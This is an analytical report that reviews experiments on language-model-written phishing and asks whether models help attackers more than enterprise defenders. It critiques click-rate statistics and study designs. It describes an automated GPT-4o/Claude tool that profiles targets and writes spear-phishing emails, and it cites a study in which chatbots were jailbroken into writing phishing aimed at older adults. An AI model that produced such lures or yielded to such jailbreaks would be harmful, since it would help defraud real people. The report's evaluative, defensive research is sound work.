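# Measuring whether language models help phishing attackers more than enterprise defenders

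## How a phishing attack works and what uplift means for each side

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, give up a password, pay money or run a file. Generic phishing sends the same message to many recipients, while spear phishing targets one person and draws on facts about them. CISA's *Phishing Guidance* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued jointly with the NSA and the FBI, names two main aims, stealing logins to gain initial access to a network and planting malicious software.

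Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help both phishing attackers and defenders. Attackers can use them to research a target and write that person a fluent message, while defenders can use them to check incoming mail for signs of fraud and sort the suspicious messages that employees report. Which side gains more depends on what a model changes at each step of an attack.

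### One attack on one company

An attacker wants to get into a mailbox in the accounts department of a hypothetical company that makes pumps and pays a few hundred suppliers.

The attacker first chooses targets, finding the names of finance staff on the company's website and their job titles and managers on a professional networking site. A sender of generic phishing needs only a list of addresses. The attacker then writes the message. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on model-written phishing, divides the text of a phishing message into four parts: a false scenario or identity, an action for the recipient to take, a cue that pressures the recipient to take it, and something that makes the action possible, usually a link. In this example, the message poses as a supplier's invoice notice, asks the recipient to sign in to view the invoice, adds that the payment run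 closes at five, and links to a copy of the company's login page.

An attacker sends twenty messages to a company's employees. Before delivering them, the company's mail system checks whether the sending server is authorized to use the address shown, compares links with lists of known bad sites, and filters the remaining messages. Eight messages get through, and three of the recipients click the link. One notices the odd web address and closes the page, but the other two type in their passwords. Many companies also require a second proof of identity at login, but CISA warns that a fake page can collect a six-digit code along with the password, and recommends login methods that resist this.

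Meanwhile a fourth recipient has reported the message. The security team deletes the remaining copies, blocks the site and resets passwords. The reset comes in time for one of the two stolen passwords, but the attacker has already used the other to open an employee's mailbox. The attacker soon emails a customer from that employee's real account, giving new bank details. Investigators call this business email compromise. Victims reported $3 billion in losses from it in 2025 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

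A model could take part at any of these points, on either side.

| Step | What a model can do for the attacker | What a model can do for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Search public sources and compile profiles | Little directly |
| Writing | Draft, translate and personalise | Refuse the request (the developer controls this, not the company) |
| Delivery | Run the sending and learn from the results | Read each message and flag deception |
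| Click | Answer a recipient who writes back | Tailor staff training to the individual |
| Password entry | Build the copied login page | Recognise pages that imitate a brand |
| Containment | Act sooner on stolen logins | Sort staff reports and alerts |
| Loss | Imitate the mailbox owner's style | Flag unusual payment requests |

The attacker's side is better documented than the defender's. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool on two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that covers an attack from collecting targets to learning from who clicked. It produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases. There is also plenty of research on the text of phishing messages, though the review by Chen and colleagues deliberately excludes message delivery and password harvesting. For the defender's side, *Toward Risk Thresholds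 for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists what one would need to know: how well technical filters work against personalised messages, how long a team takes on average to contain an intrusion, and how often organisations update their detection models. The list is a plan for collecting evidence, and the paper gives no figures for several of its items.

### Counting compromises

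Each step passes on only part of what reaches it, so the number of successful attacks is a product:

**compromises = messages sent × share not blocked × click rate × conversion rate × share not contained in time**

For the pump maker that is 20 × 8/20 × 3/8 × 2/3 × 1/2, which comes to one.

A compromise is an attack that yields the attacker something usable, such as a working password or a payment. The click rate is the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient clicked, here three of eight, or 37.5%. Some studies divide by messages sent instead, which would give three of twenty, or 15%. That rate can mislead when a filter treats two kinds of message differently, because it combines how persuasive the messages are with how many get delivered. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that become a compromise or revenue. Within the product, it counts passwords and payments before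 the security team has reacted, and the last factor removes those that the team cancels in time. An experiment without a security team cannot measure that last factor.

A change in one factor is not enough to predict how many accounts will be compromised, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 messages, the filter lets 10% through, 10% of recipients click, 30% of clicks yield a password and half of those escape containment. The result is 15 compromises. If a model doubles the click rate, there are 30. If the company's filter then improves from stopping 90% of messages to stopping 95%, half as many get through and the total returns to 15. If the attacker instead sends ten times as many messages against the original filter, there are 75 compromises even if the click rate falls to half its original level.

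Language models may well affect spear phishing most by increasing the number of emails attackers can send. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of participants clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as clicked on emails written by human experts. The tool therefore offered experts no gain in click rate, but it removed the hours of expert work that used to keep spear phishing scarce.

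Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the same kind of product with more factors. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They split the gain from AI into efficacy (attacks succeed more often), volume (more attacks) and targets (richer or better-defended victims come within reach). Across nine scenarios, one of them phishing by amateurs, no single factor dominated. These results are estimates by experts and by language models playing experts, not observations, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. When nine human experts estimated a ransomware scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot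 exceed one. A click rate of 54% cannot double, for example, but the number of messages has no such limit, and a click experiment cannot measure its growth because it fixes that number in advance.

The factors also depend on one another. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for the chance of each step given success at the one before, and the factors in the product above should be read the same way. For example, a filter can recognise a hundred thousand near-identical messages more easily than twenty individually written ones, and each of the hundred thousand recipients has a chance to report the message. Multiplying a click rate from one study by a detection figure from another may therefore give a result that doesn't apply to any real company.

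### What uplift means

Uplift is the change that access to a model causes in an actor's results, compared with the same actor without it. An attacker who used a model last week did not also spend that week targeting the same staff without one, so researchers have to estimate the missing result from a like-for-like baseline, a comparison group that differs only in model access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes improvement. The objection is fair, and measures of uplift must allow for zero or negative values. For example, a security analyst who accepts a model's wrong verdict on a message does worse than they would have without the model.

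Raw ability, unlike uplift, is what a model can do on a test with no human user in the comparison. A high score does not imply that people who use the model will do better at real tasks. Even test scores are scarce for phishing. Murray and colleagues found no social engineering benchmark that suited their method, so they inferred attackers' gains from two tests of hacking skill, one made of security puzzles and the other of real software flaws. They list this as a limitation.

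Uplift also depends on who is using the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift should be defined using an explicit model of the risk, such as a lone actor with little skill and few resources. The same approach suits phishing, because a newcomer who writes poor English may gain a great deal from a language model that adds almost nothing for a crew with templates that already work. A usable claim about uplift therefore has to specify the people, the task, the comparison and the period. For example, a study might report that over four weeks, junior security testers with access to a given model achieved X more compromises per thousand messages sent to a consenting firm than the same kind of testers using ordinary web search.

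Marginal uplift compares a new model with the best tools already available, rather than with no model at all. Those tools include older models and open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download and run. If last year's free model already writes a convincing invoice notice, a new one may have large uplift over unaided writing but hardly any marginal uplift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which comparison they mean, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds other possible baselines, such as the company's own previous model. Evaluators need to measure both uplift over no model and marginal uplift, because comparing each release only with the newest rival can hide a cumulative increase. If five releases in a row each raise compromises by 10% over the one before, the total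 increase is 61%, though no single release looks alarming.

For defenders too, uplift depends on what a model adds to the tools they already have, and studies of detectors can easily fail to measure this. If a company's filter already stops 97 of 100 phishing emails, a model that flags the same 97 is worth little, because any uplift has to come from catching the other three.

It is hard to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that control groups in uplift studies usually keep basic internet access, and that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. Any help the control group gets from these tools reduces the measured uplift. ChatGPT alone reportedly had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so volunteers who never use such tools are hard to find.

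### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The three questions about uplift are whether attackers gain from models if defences stay as they are, whether defenders gain if attacks stay as they are, and whether compromises rise or fall when both sides use models. Even if each side gains when the other stays the same, compromises could rise or fall when both use models.

The third question can't be answered by subtracting one of the first two answers from the other, because a detector may do better or worse on model-written mail than on the older phishing in its test set. To their credit, Heiding and colleagues studied both sides, arguing that offence alone gives an incomplete picture. But they counted clicks among 101 people and tested detection separately on 381 emails, so their results address only the first two questions. Answering the third requires a trial that tests attackers with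 and without a model against defenders with and without one, in all four combinations.

Published judgments about which side is ahead often rest on other kinds of evidence. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Much of the review grades each step of attack and defence by whether AI use has appeared in research papers, in real incidents or on a large scale. These grades track adoption but don't measure the size of any effect, and a widely used technique can still have little effect.

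*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a mathematical analysis, concluded that AI's effect on phishing may be overestimated but that more attacks could go undetected. According to Jackson and colleagues, only the optimistic forecasts in that paper predicted that AI would match human experts, at a click rate of 30%. In a later experiment by Heiding's team, AI far exceeded that rate, though only with a small group of volunteers recruited around universities.

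A commentary in War on the Rocks rejects the question of whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall and argues that policymakers should look for especially vulnerable targets in specific situations. This is partly right, because a bank with phishing-resistant logins and analysts working overnight differs on every factor from a dental practice with neither, and the same model could leave one safer and the other worse off. That is a reason to calculate the product separately for each kind of target, but the third question still applies to each.

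### How good is a filter?

Three numbers describe a mail defence. The detection rate is the share of phishing messages the filter flags. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages it flags. The base rate is the share of all incoming mail that is phishing, which depends on the mail the company receives and not on the filter.

None of these measures is enough on its own. A filter can reach a perfect detection rate by flagging every message, which makes email useless. If phishing is rare, even a filter that flags nothing can have high accuracy, the share of all messages it classifies correctly. And where legitimate mail vastly outnumbers phishing, even a small false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Reviewing those flags can delay the response to a real attack and so worsen the last factor of the product. Wrongly blocking a customer's order also costs money,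 and a count of compromises doesn't include that loss.

"Share not blocked" equals one minus the detection rate only if the system withholds the messages it flags. Some systems instead deliver them with a warning banner, and any effect of the banner shows up in the click rate.

### More uplift, in what unit?

If an attacker's click rate rises by 20 percentage points and a defender's detection rate rises by 5, those figures alone don't show who gained more, because they are shares of different things. In the worked example above, a 5-point gain in detection offset a doubling of clicks. Comparing them requires multiplying each change through to the number of compromises it adds or prevents, for the same company over the same period.

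The number of compromises is an imperfect measure because compromises differ so much in value. A model that helped attackers pick richer victims would raise losses without changing the number of compromises. Phishing and spoofing drew more complaints to the FBI in 2024 than any other type of crime (193,407, by the count Jackson and colleagues cite), with reported losses of just over $70 million. IC3's list of the ten costliest crime types of 2025 omits phishing but ranks business email compromise second. Part of this gap probably comes from how crimes are recorded, since a stolen password that leads to a fraudulent bank transfer can be recorded under the transfer.

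Murray and colleagues therefore express everything as expected economic damage per year, in US dollars. This lets them count wrongly blocked mail and analysts' hours in the same unit. But it requires more data and a choice about whose money to count, because a company can spend far more on cleaning up after an intrusion than the intruder earns from it.

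## Smaller experiments that count clicks

Estimating the number of compromises requires a value for every factor in the product, and the click rate is the easiest to measure by experiment. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign each to one type of email, send harmless messages with a tracking link, and count who clicks. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in how trusting or careful their members are, so a large enough gap in clicks must come from the emails. The link opens a page about the study that doesn't ask for a password, so these experiments don't measure the conversion rate.

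### Gift-card emails in 2023

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, sent offers of a Starbucks gift card to 112 people in the summer of 2023. They recruited through flyers and mailing lists around universities, told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, and promised each a $5 Amazon gift card. Each of the four groups received a different email:

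- The control group received an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers, and 19–28% clicked.
- GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, wrote an email that drew clicks from 30–44%.
- The researchers wrote one themselves, following a set of rules for deceptive email called the V-Triad, and 69–79% clicked.
- An email that combined GPT-4 with those rules drew clicks from 43–81%.

The lower figure in each range divides clicks by everyone in the group. The upper figure leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up survey, because they may not have been reading their email. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered. This exclusion removes only non-clickers, so it can only raise the click rate, and it affected the groups very unequally. Judging by the two figures for the combined email, the team dropped almost half of that group, compared with about one in eight of those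 who got the experts' email. The click rate for the experts' email is 26 points higher than for the combined email on the lower figures, but two points lower on the upper ones. The paper's conclusion that experts working with a model did as well as experts alone, or better, therefore depends on the upper figures. The lower figures are safer to use because they keep everyone who was randomly assigned to each group.

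The lure is also a problem because the volunteers were expecting a gift card from the study and the email offered them one. Its footer explained that it came from a research project, not Starbucks, so some of those who clicked may simply have been collecting their reward. The experts' email also had a logo and named the recipient's university, while GPT-4's email did neither, so part of the gap between them may come from layout and targeting.

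With about 28 people per group, the 11-point lead of GPT-4's email over the control could easily be due to chance, but the experts' 39-point lead over GPT-4 is unlikely to be. So in 2023, the email GPT-4 wrote from a short request did much worse than the one experts wrote.

### Automated spear phishing in 2024

In their next experiment, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2026, Heiding and colleagues had models research each target as well as write the emails. They again recruited people around universities, 101 in all, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field when they signed up. For the two automated groups, GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each target, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write a personalized email. The tool worked alone for one of these groups. For the other, two of the researchers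 checked the profile and the email and could correct either before sending.

| Group | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

One passage of the paper swaps the sizes of the two automated groups, so the counts here follow the version that matches its percentages. The 95% interval is the range of true click rates that fit reasonably well with the observed count. It is wide because each group is so small that one more click moves its rate by about four points.

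The 88% of profiles counted as accurate were correct and detailed enough to use. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else. The researchers graded the profiles themselves, and the volunteers had made the search easier by supplying their university and field. An attacker with only a name would probably do worse, but one who starts from a company's staff page, as in the pump-maker example, has about as much information as the tool had.

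### Did the model match the experts?

The two click rates are almost identical, and the paper describes the automated emails as performing on par with those of human experts. But the true difference could be about 27 percentage points in either direction. The researchers planned for 100 to 125 participants, enough to detect a large effect. That is a sensible size for comparing personalised email with spam, but far too small to show that two kinds of email are equally good. Narrowing the uncertainty to 10 percentage points either way would take about 190 people in each group.

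Pooling the two automated groups reduces the uncertainty a little, and the human edits were slight enough to justify this. The researchers corrected 8% of the profiles and 48% of the texts, but three-quarters of the text edits changed only a word or a few. Together the two groups had 28 clicks from 51 people, or 55%. The difference from the experts is still uncertain by about 24 percentage points, because the expert group had only 24 people.

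Everyone in the expert group received the same email, so a larger group would not have fixed the comparison. Members of the research team wrote the email, posing as a well-known researcher inviting applications to a cross-disciplinary project with few places and a deadline. The 54% is the click rate of that one email, and another email by the same people might have had quite a different rate. Their gift-card email from the year before, written by the same rules for a similar audience, had a click rate of at least 69%.

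The experts also had to write one email to suit a whole group of students and researchers, while the model's emails could mention each recipient's own projects. About 40% of people in the automated groups said that the personal content made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. An expert who spent half an hour on each target could have used the same details. So the experiment compares a model that researches every target with experts who research none. Attackers may well face that choice in practice, since expert time is scarce, but the result doesn't show that the model writes as well as an expert.

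A formatting mistake further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the remaining 25 words of the message, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who got the email as intended, five clicked, or 38%, which would put the automated emails 15 points ahead of the experts. But with only 13 people, the interval around that 38% runs from 18% to 64%, and the difference in click rates between the two versions of the link may be due to chance. These results therefore don't justify replacing the claim of a tie with a claim that the model won.

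The control email is also a weak baseline. The team took real spam offering a paid research workshop and edited the text until ordinary mail filters accepted it. They expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click, but 12% did. The click rate for the fully automated emails was 42 percentage points higher, with an interval from 17 to 61, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But this difference doesn't measure uplift, because the emails also differed in the offer, the personal detail and the persuasive technique, and an attacker without a model is not limited to stock spam. The tool also relied on some human expertise, since specialists had written and refined its long instructions.

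The volunteers had agreed to receive emails tailored to them, so an unfamiliar sender with an offer in their field was roughly what they had been told to expect. Because this affects all four groups, it is a smaller problem for the comparisons between them than for the 54% figure, which some industry reports have repeated as if it applied to phishing in general.

The two experiments are weak evidence of a trend, even though the model's emails went from far behind the experts' to level with them in a year. The lure, the models and the amount of personal research all changed between the two, and the experts' own click rate fell by at least 15 points. Heiding and colleagues also report that 71% of the 2024 emails needed no changes, against 25% in 2023. That fits with better models, but the researchers graded the emails themselves, and the 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests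 they graded very few emails that year.

The study still shows that a tool built on 2024 models could research people and write to each of them individually with no human work per message. At least a third of the volunteers it wrote to clicked, clearly more than for recycled spam. Matching experts exactly hardly matters to an attacker who gains mainly by sending many messages.

### Older adults, and what to divide by

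*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested model-written phishing on people outside universities. Working with Reuters journalists, the researchers recruited 108 volunteers through a large community for older people in southern California and a computer club for older people in the north of the state. Each volunteer agreed to take part in a study about emails and received between one and three messages, with lures such as a free coffee at a charity event or a discount programme. Meta AI, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT wrote the messages. The experiment had no human-written emails and no control group, so it cannot show whether the chatbots made any difference.

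Twelve of the volunteers clicked (11%, with an interval from about 6% to 18%). The paper calls them "compromised", but they only opened a link to a page about the study. Nobody knows how many would have handed over money or a password.

The 11% is the share of people who clicked. The researchers sent 268 emails, and 4.5% of them drew a click. For comparison, Reuters (2025) cites a 5.8% success rate for simulated phishing emails that clients of the security company Proofpoint send to their own employees. That rate is a share of emails sent, so the matching figure for the chatbots is 4.5%, which is slightly lower. Using the 11% instead would make the chatbots' emails look about twice as effective as ordinary test phishing. Even the matching comparison reveals little about the chatbots, because retired volunteers and employees at work differ in too many ways.

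The click rate could be too high or too low. Reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, and Reuters acknowledges that this may have raised the number of clicks. Heiding and Lermen point out that people who know they are in a study about emails, and who get several within a few days, may be more careful than usual. The experiment cannot show which effect was larger.

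The experiment also can't rank the chatbots, as Reuters warns. Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks from 91 messages, Grok's drew three from 83, and Claude's drew one from 22. DeepSeek's 40 messages and ChatGPT's 33 drew none. (The message counts add up to 269, one more than the reported total.) Zero clicks in 33 messages is compatible with a true click rate of about 10%, higher than the 9% observed for Meta AI. The experiment used only nine different emails, so a high click rate may also be due to the offer in the email rather than the chatbot that wrote it.

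### A comparison with novice writers

Measuring how much a model helps a newcomer to phishing requires comparing its messages with those that inexperienced people write without one. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; journal version August 2026), from a team at Brigham Young University, came closer to this than the experiments above, though it measured intentions and not clicks. It compared text messages by GPT-4 with messages by 99 students who were studying cybersecurity or taking a course on deception. GPT-4 and the students worked from the same short instructions, which gave a few facts about the target's job, hobbies or social media posts. The students had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages.

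Forty-one people supplied personal details, and 25 of them came back for an interview. Each got 12 printed messages written for them, six by GPT-4 and six by students, and were not told at first that the messages were simulated phishing. They ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would click. Because everyone judged both kinds, differences in how trusting people are largely cancel out, which makes the comparison more precise than if the 25 had been split into separate groups. The test is less realistic than a live one, because saying you would click on a printed message is not the same as clicking on a phone.

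Participants said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The 95% interval for this 6.7-point difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's, so the study shows neither that GPT-4 was better nor that the two were equal. The subject of the message made a clearer difference. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts.

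Some features of the design may have biased the comparison. Reviewers discarded about a third of the students' messages as incomplete or unusable, which helped the human side. But most students had typed a placeholder where the link should go, and the researchers replaced it with a generic shortened link. Ten of the 25 participants said shortened links made them suspicious, and only one of GPT-4's messages had needed such a link added. GPT-4's messages were also about 40% longer, and longer messages generally did better. When Francia and colleagues accounted for length and topic, GPT-4's estimated advantage shrank further.

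News coverage in September 2026 dropped most of this uncertainty. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than human-written ones, and the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) repeated the university's statement that AI messages "fooled" people 28% of the time. Both also reported that AI matched or beat humans about 80% of the time. In the paper, GPT-4 did better with 12 participants, the students did better with seven, and six were tied. GPT-4 therefore matched or beat the students with 18 of the 25 participants (72%), while the students matched or beat GPT-4 with 13.

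Francia and colleagues estimate that their design would need about 100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7-point difference, and about 165 for a five-point difference. An experiment that sends each person a single real message would need roughly 650 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 6.7-point difference, because each person no longer judges both kinds of message.

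## Large experiments inside organisations

Large employers have enough staff for experiments with hundreds of people in each group. Many already run phishing simulations, in which the security team sends staff harmless phishing messages and records who clicks. Researchers who join such an exercise get thousands of recipients who never signed up for a study about email, but they have to accept the employer's conditions, such as warning staff beforehand.

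### Four kinds of email at one university

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested model-written and human-written versions of both generic and spear phishing on 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany.

For the model-written spear phishing, a program searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. Language models then extracted facts about the person, wrote a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented academics and wrote the email. Most emails were conference invitations, offers to collaborate or similar university business. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and anyone can download them. They ran on a single graphics processor, and each email cost about three US cents.

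A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human spear-phishing emails for 100 randomly chosen people. The researcher used the same information and invented senders, and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each target. The human-written generic email was a password notice that imitated the university's file-sharing service. GPT-4o wrote the other generic email, an invitation to a survey about internal communication.

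A week before the first emails, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming, gave them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. It also added the sending server to its mail filter's list of approved senders, although the filter had flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team tested it. Anyone who clicked saw a page of advice that didn't ask for a password, so this experiment too measured only clicks.

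| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate | Click rate among people with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing by small models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing by one expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 6.8% (18 of 264) |
| Generic, by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 4.9% (14 of 283) |

The published 10.0% for the models is a share of emails sent, while the other three published rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the models' rate is 10.4%. The paper's detailed breakdown has the same inconsistency. It lists 6.0% and 4.7% for the generic emails in the last column, but as shares of emails delivered these rates are 6.8% and 4.9%.

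### Recalculating the headline

According to the paper, personalisation by language models raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. That figure is the click rate for all spear phishing (354 of 3,276) divided by the click rate for all generic phishing (144 of 3,653), so it includes the expert's very successful emails. Without them, the factor is 2.6.

A larger problem is that the two kinds of email went to different people. A model can only personalise an email to someone it can find information about, and the search found nothing on 3,731 of the staff. All of them got a generic email, and they make up 85% of the people who received one. Only 3.6% of them clicked, compared with 5.9% of the people with public information who also got a generic email. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Perhaps some addresses with no trace on the web belong to people who seldom read their mail. Whatever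 the reason, part of the 2.74 comes from who received the emails rather than what the emails contained.

Czybik and colleagues had anticipated this and randomly assigned 600 people with public information to the generic emails. Compared with this like-for-like baseline, the models' spear phishing drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as GPT-4o's generic email (95% interval 0.96 to 2.4) and 2.1 times as many as the human-written one (1.2 to 3.5). The intervals are wide because the baseline contains only 32 clicks. Combining the two generic emails gives a ratio of 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5). Personalised emails therefore very probably drew more clicks, but "almost triple" overstates the best estimate.

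Even these ratios don't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the pretexts differed too. The personalised emails were mostly academic invitations, while the non-personalised ones were password notices or survey requests. An invitation with no personal details might also have worked better than a password notice. Testing this would have required another group that received a standard conference invitation from the same invented senders.

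The password notice may also have been unusually easy to spot. It closely followed messages from the university's earlier phishing exercises, and staff had just received a reminder about phishing. Two exercises in 2024, also with password pretexts, had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff. The models' 10.4% is 1.5 to 2 times those rates, though the comparison is rough because the years and recipients differ.

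Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound because staff had been warned, and they cite an earlier field experiment in which people without a warning clicked more. That is reasonable for the rates, but the ratio need not be a lower bound, because a warning that helps people recognise password notices but not conference invitations would make it larger.

### Why did longer profiles draw fewer clicks?

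The team divided people with public information into three equal groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. Only 6.3% of people with long profiles clicked, compared with 12.1% of those with medium profiles and 12.7% of those with short ones, although one would expect more information to make an email more convincing.

The generic emails help to interpret this, because some people in each group received one. Their click rates were 5.5%, 6.6% and 5.5%. Personalisation therefore roughly doubled clicks among people with short and medium profiles and made no measurable difference among people with long ones. (With ten clicks on generic emails in the long-profile group, a gain or loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed.)

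Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing and drifting off topic instead of using concrete details. They support this by counting the words each email shared with its profile. In the long-profile group, 70% of emails had very little overlap with the main terms of the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. But these are small differences to explain a halving of the click rate. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of the words in a shorter one, so emails based on long profiles probably reused more words in total.

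Another possibility is that the recipients differed. People with a lot of public information at a university are often senior academics, who get unsolicited conference invitations every week and may have learned to ignore them. That would fit with their ordinary click rate on the generic emails. Nobody can check this by breaking down the results by job, because the staff council allowed the study only on condition that clicks stayed anonymous.

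Profile length is also an imperfect measure of how much is publicly known about someone. The models sometimes combined people with similar names into one profile, which would tend to make it longer.

### An expert with seven minutes per email

The experiment's closest like-for-like comparison is between the expert and the models. Both wrote to randomly chosen people with public information, using the same web pages and senders. The expert's emails drew 2.3 times as many clicks as the models' did (interval 1.6 to 3.4).

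The tie between experts and models in the 101-person study by Heiding and colleagues is consistent with this, because those experts did not personalise their email, whereas the expert in Braunschweig did. The Braunschweig models were also much weaker than those Heiding's team used. A stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap, since Czybik and colleagues found in a small trial with consenting people that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models.

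It is unknown how much more effective better models would be. The paper treats the expert's 24.2% as an upper bound on what they could achieve, without good reason. One person produced that result by spending seven minutes on each email, and a model that reads fifty pages about each target could do better. The 24.2% also doesn't describe experts in general. The interval around it, 17% to 34%, accounts for chance in which 99 people received the emails, but not for differences between expert writers.

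### Eleven months at another university

*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer series of data, from a large public university in the United States. The university's security team sends staff a simulated phishing email every month, and the paper uses the results from January to November 2023, when each round went to between 6,000 and 9,000 people. People wrote the emails for the first ten months, and GPT-4 wrote the November emails.

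The researchers helped design the October and November rounds, which focused on lateral phishing, where emails come from an account inside the organisation, such as a colleague's mailbox that an attacker has taken over. Some of the emails appeared to come from the recipient's own supervisor. Unlike the experiments with volunteers, this exercise also recorded how many people entered data on the linked page.

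| Author and month | Pretext | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, October | Supervisor asks for photos for a presentation | 4,539 | 37% | 7.7% | 21% |
| People, October | Urgent request from human resources for contact details | 4,317 | 15% | 6.8% | 45% |
| GPT-4, November | Supervisor asks for ideas for a holiday party | 6,070 | 23% | 10.0% | 44% |
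| GPT-4, November | New food options on campus | 2,925 | 4% | 0.2% | 5% |

Overall, 27% of recipients clicked in October and 17% in November, but similar shares entered data (7.3% and 6.8%). Galiopoulos and colleagues conclude that under certain conditions model-written emails can have an impact comparable to that of human-written ones.

We can't conclude much more than that from the data, because the emails' author, month and pretext all changed at once. The researchers classed GPT-4's email about food with the human-resources email as "critical internal communications", but a new menu is hardly critical, and people don't expect to log in to read one. Most of the staff had also received a fake email claiming to be from their supervisor or human resources only a month earlier, and those who entered data had been sent for training. If that made people more careful, it put GPT-4's email at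 a disadvantage.

The last column, the conversion rate, is more useful. It ranges from 5% to 45% within two months at a single employer. Of the two emails from supervisors, the human-written one drew far more clicks, but the one by GPT-4 got more people to enter data. This is probably because people who are about to type into a shared spreadsheet expect to have to sign in. A study that measured only clicks would have ranked these two emails in the wrong order for an attacker who wants passwords.

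The November round also included a cleaner test of a smaller change. About half of the people who got the party email saw their first name at the top, and the other half saw "Hi Team". The pretext, month and author were the same for both groups. Of those addressed by name, 20% clicked, compared with 26% of the others. With about 3,000 people in each group, that difference is not due to chance. Adding a name apparently doesn't always help, perhaps because a supervisor who wants ideas for a party would normally write to everyone. Both versions did use a more useful fact about the recipient, the identity of their supervisor.

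In 2025 the same team published a journal paper, with Bethany as first author, on a study with 9,129 recipients. Czybik and colleagues summarise it as finding that lateral phishing messages written by language models can match those written by people.

### Two more experiments with large totals

Two other experiments from 2025 had even more recipients, but they add less evidence than their size suggests. Marie Weinz and colleagues sent test phishing emails to 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. Czybik and colleagues, who reviewed the study, give its main results as click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and model-written emails that sometimes did better than traditional ones. The model used public material about each company, such as its posts and reviews by employees, so the emails were tailored to the company rather than the individual.

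The tens of thousands of recipients in larger organisations don't make the 30% click rate at the smallest company more precise. That company received only 60 emails, spread over three kinds of message, one of which hid the link in a QR code. If the team divided them evenly, 30% would mean six people out of 20, with a confidence interval from 15% to 52%.

Nathan Sniegowski's master's thesis at Marquette University covered 23,743 recipients and tested models fine-tuned for the task. According to Czybik and colleagues, Sniegowski concluded that the emails often seemed more credible because they suited their context and were better written. This finding can't be compared with the ratios from Braunschweig, which measure clicks rather than perceived credibility.

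### Why averaging the click rates would mislead

Click rates for model-written phishing range from about 4% for the generic email at Braunschweig to 54% among the volunteers in Heiding's study. The experiments measured different things, so an average of these rates, even weighted by study size, should not be treated as the click rate of AI phishing.

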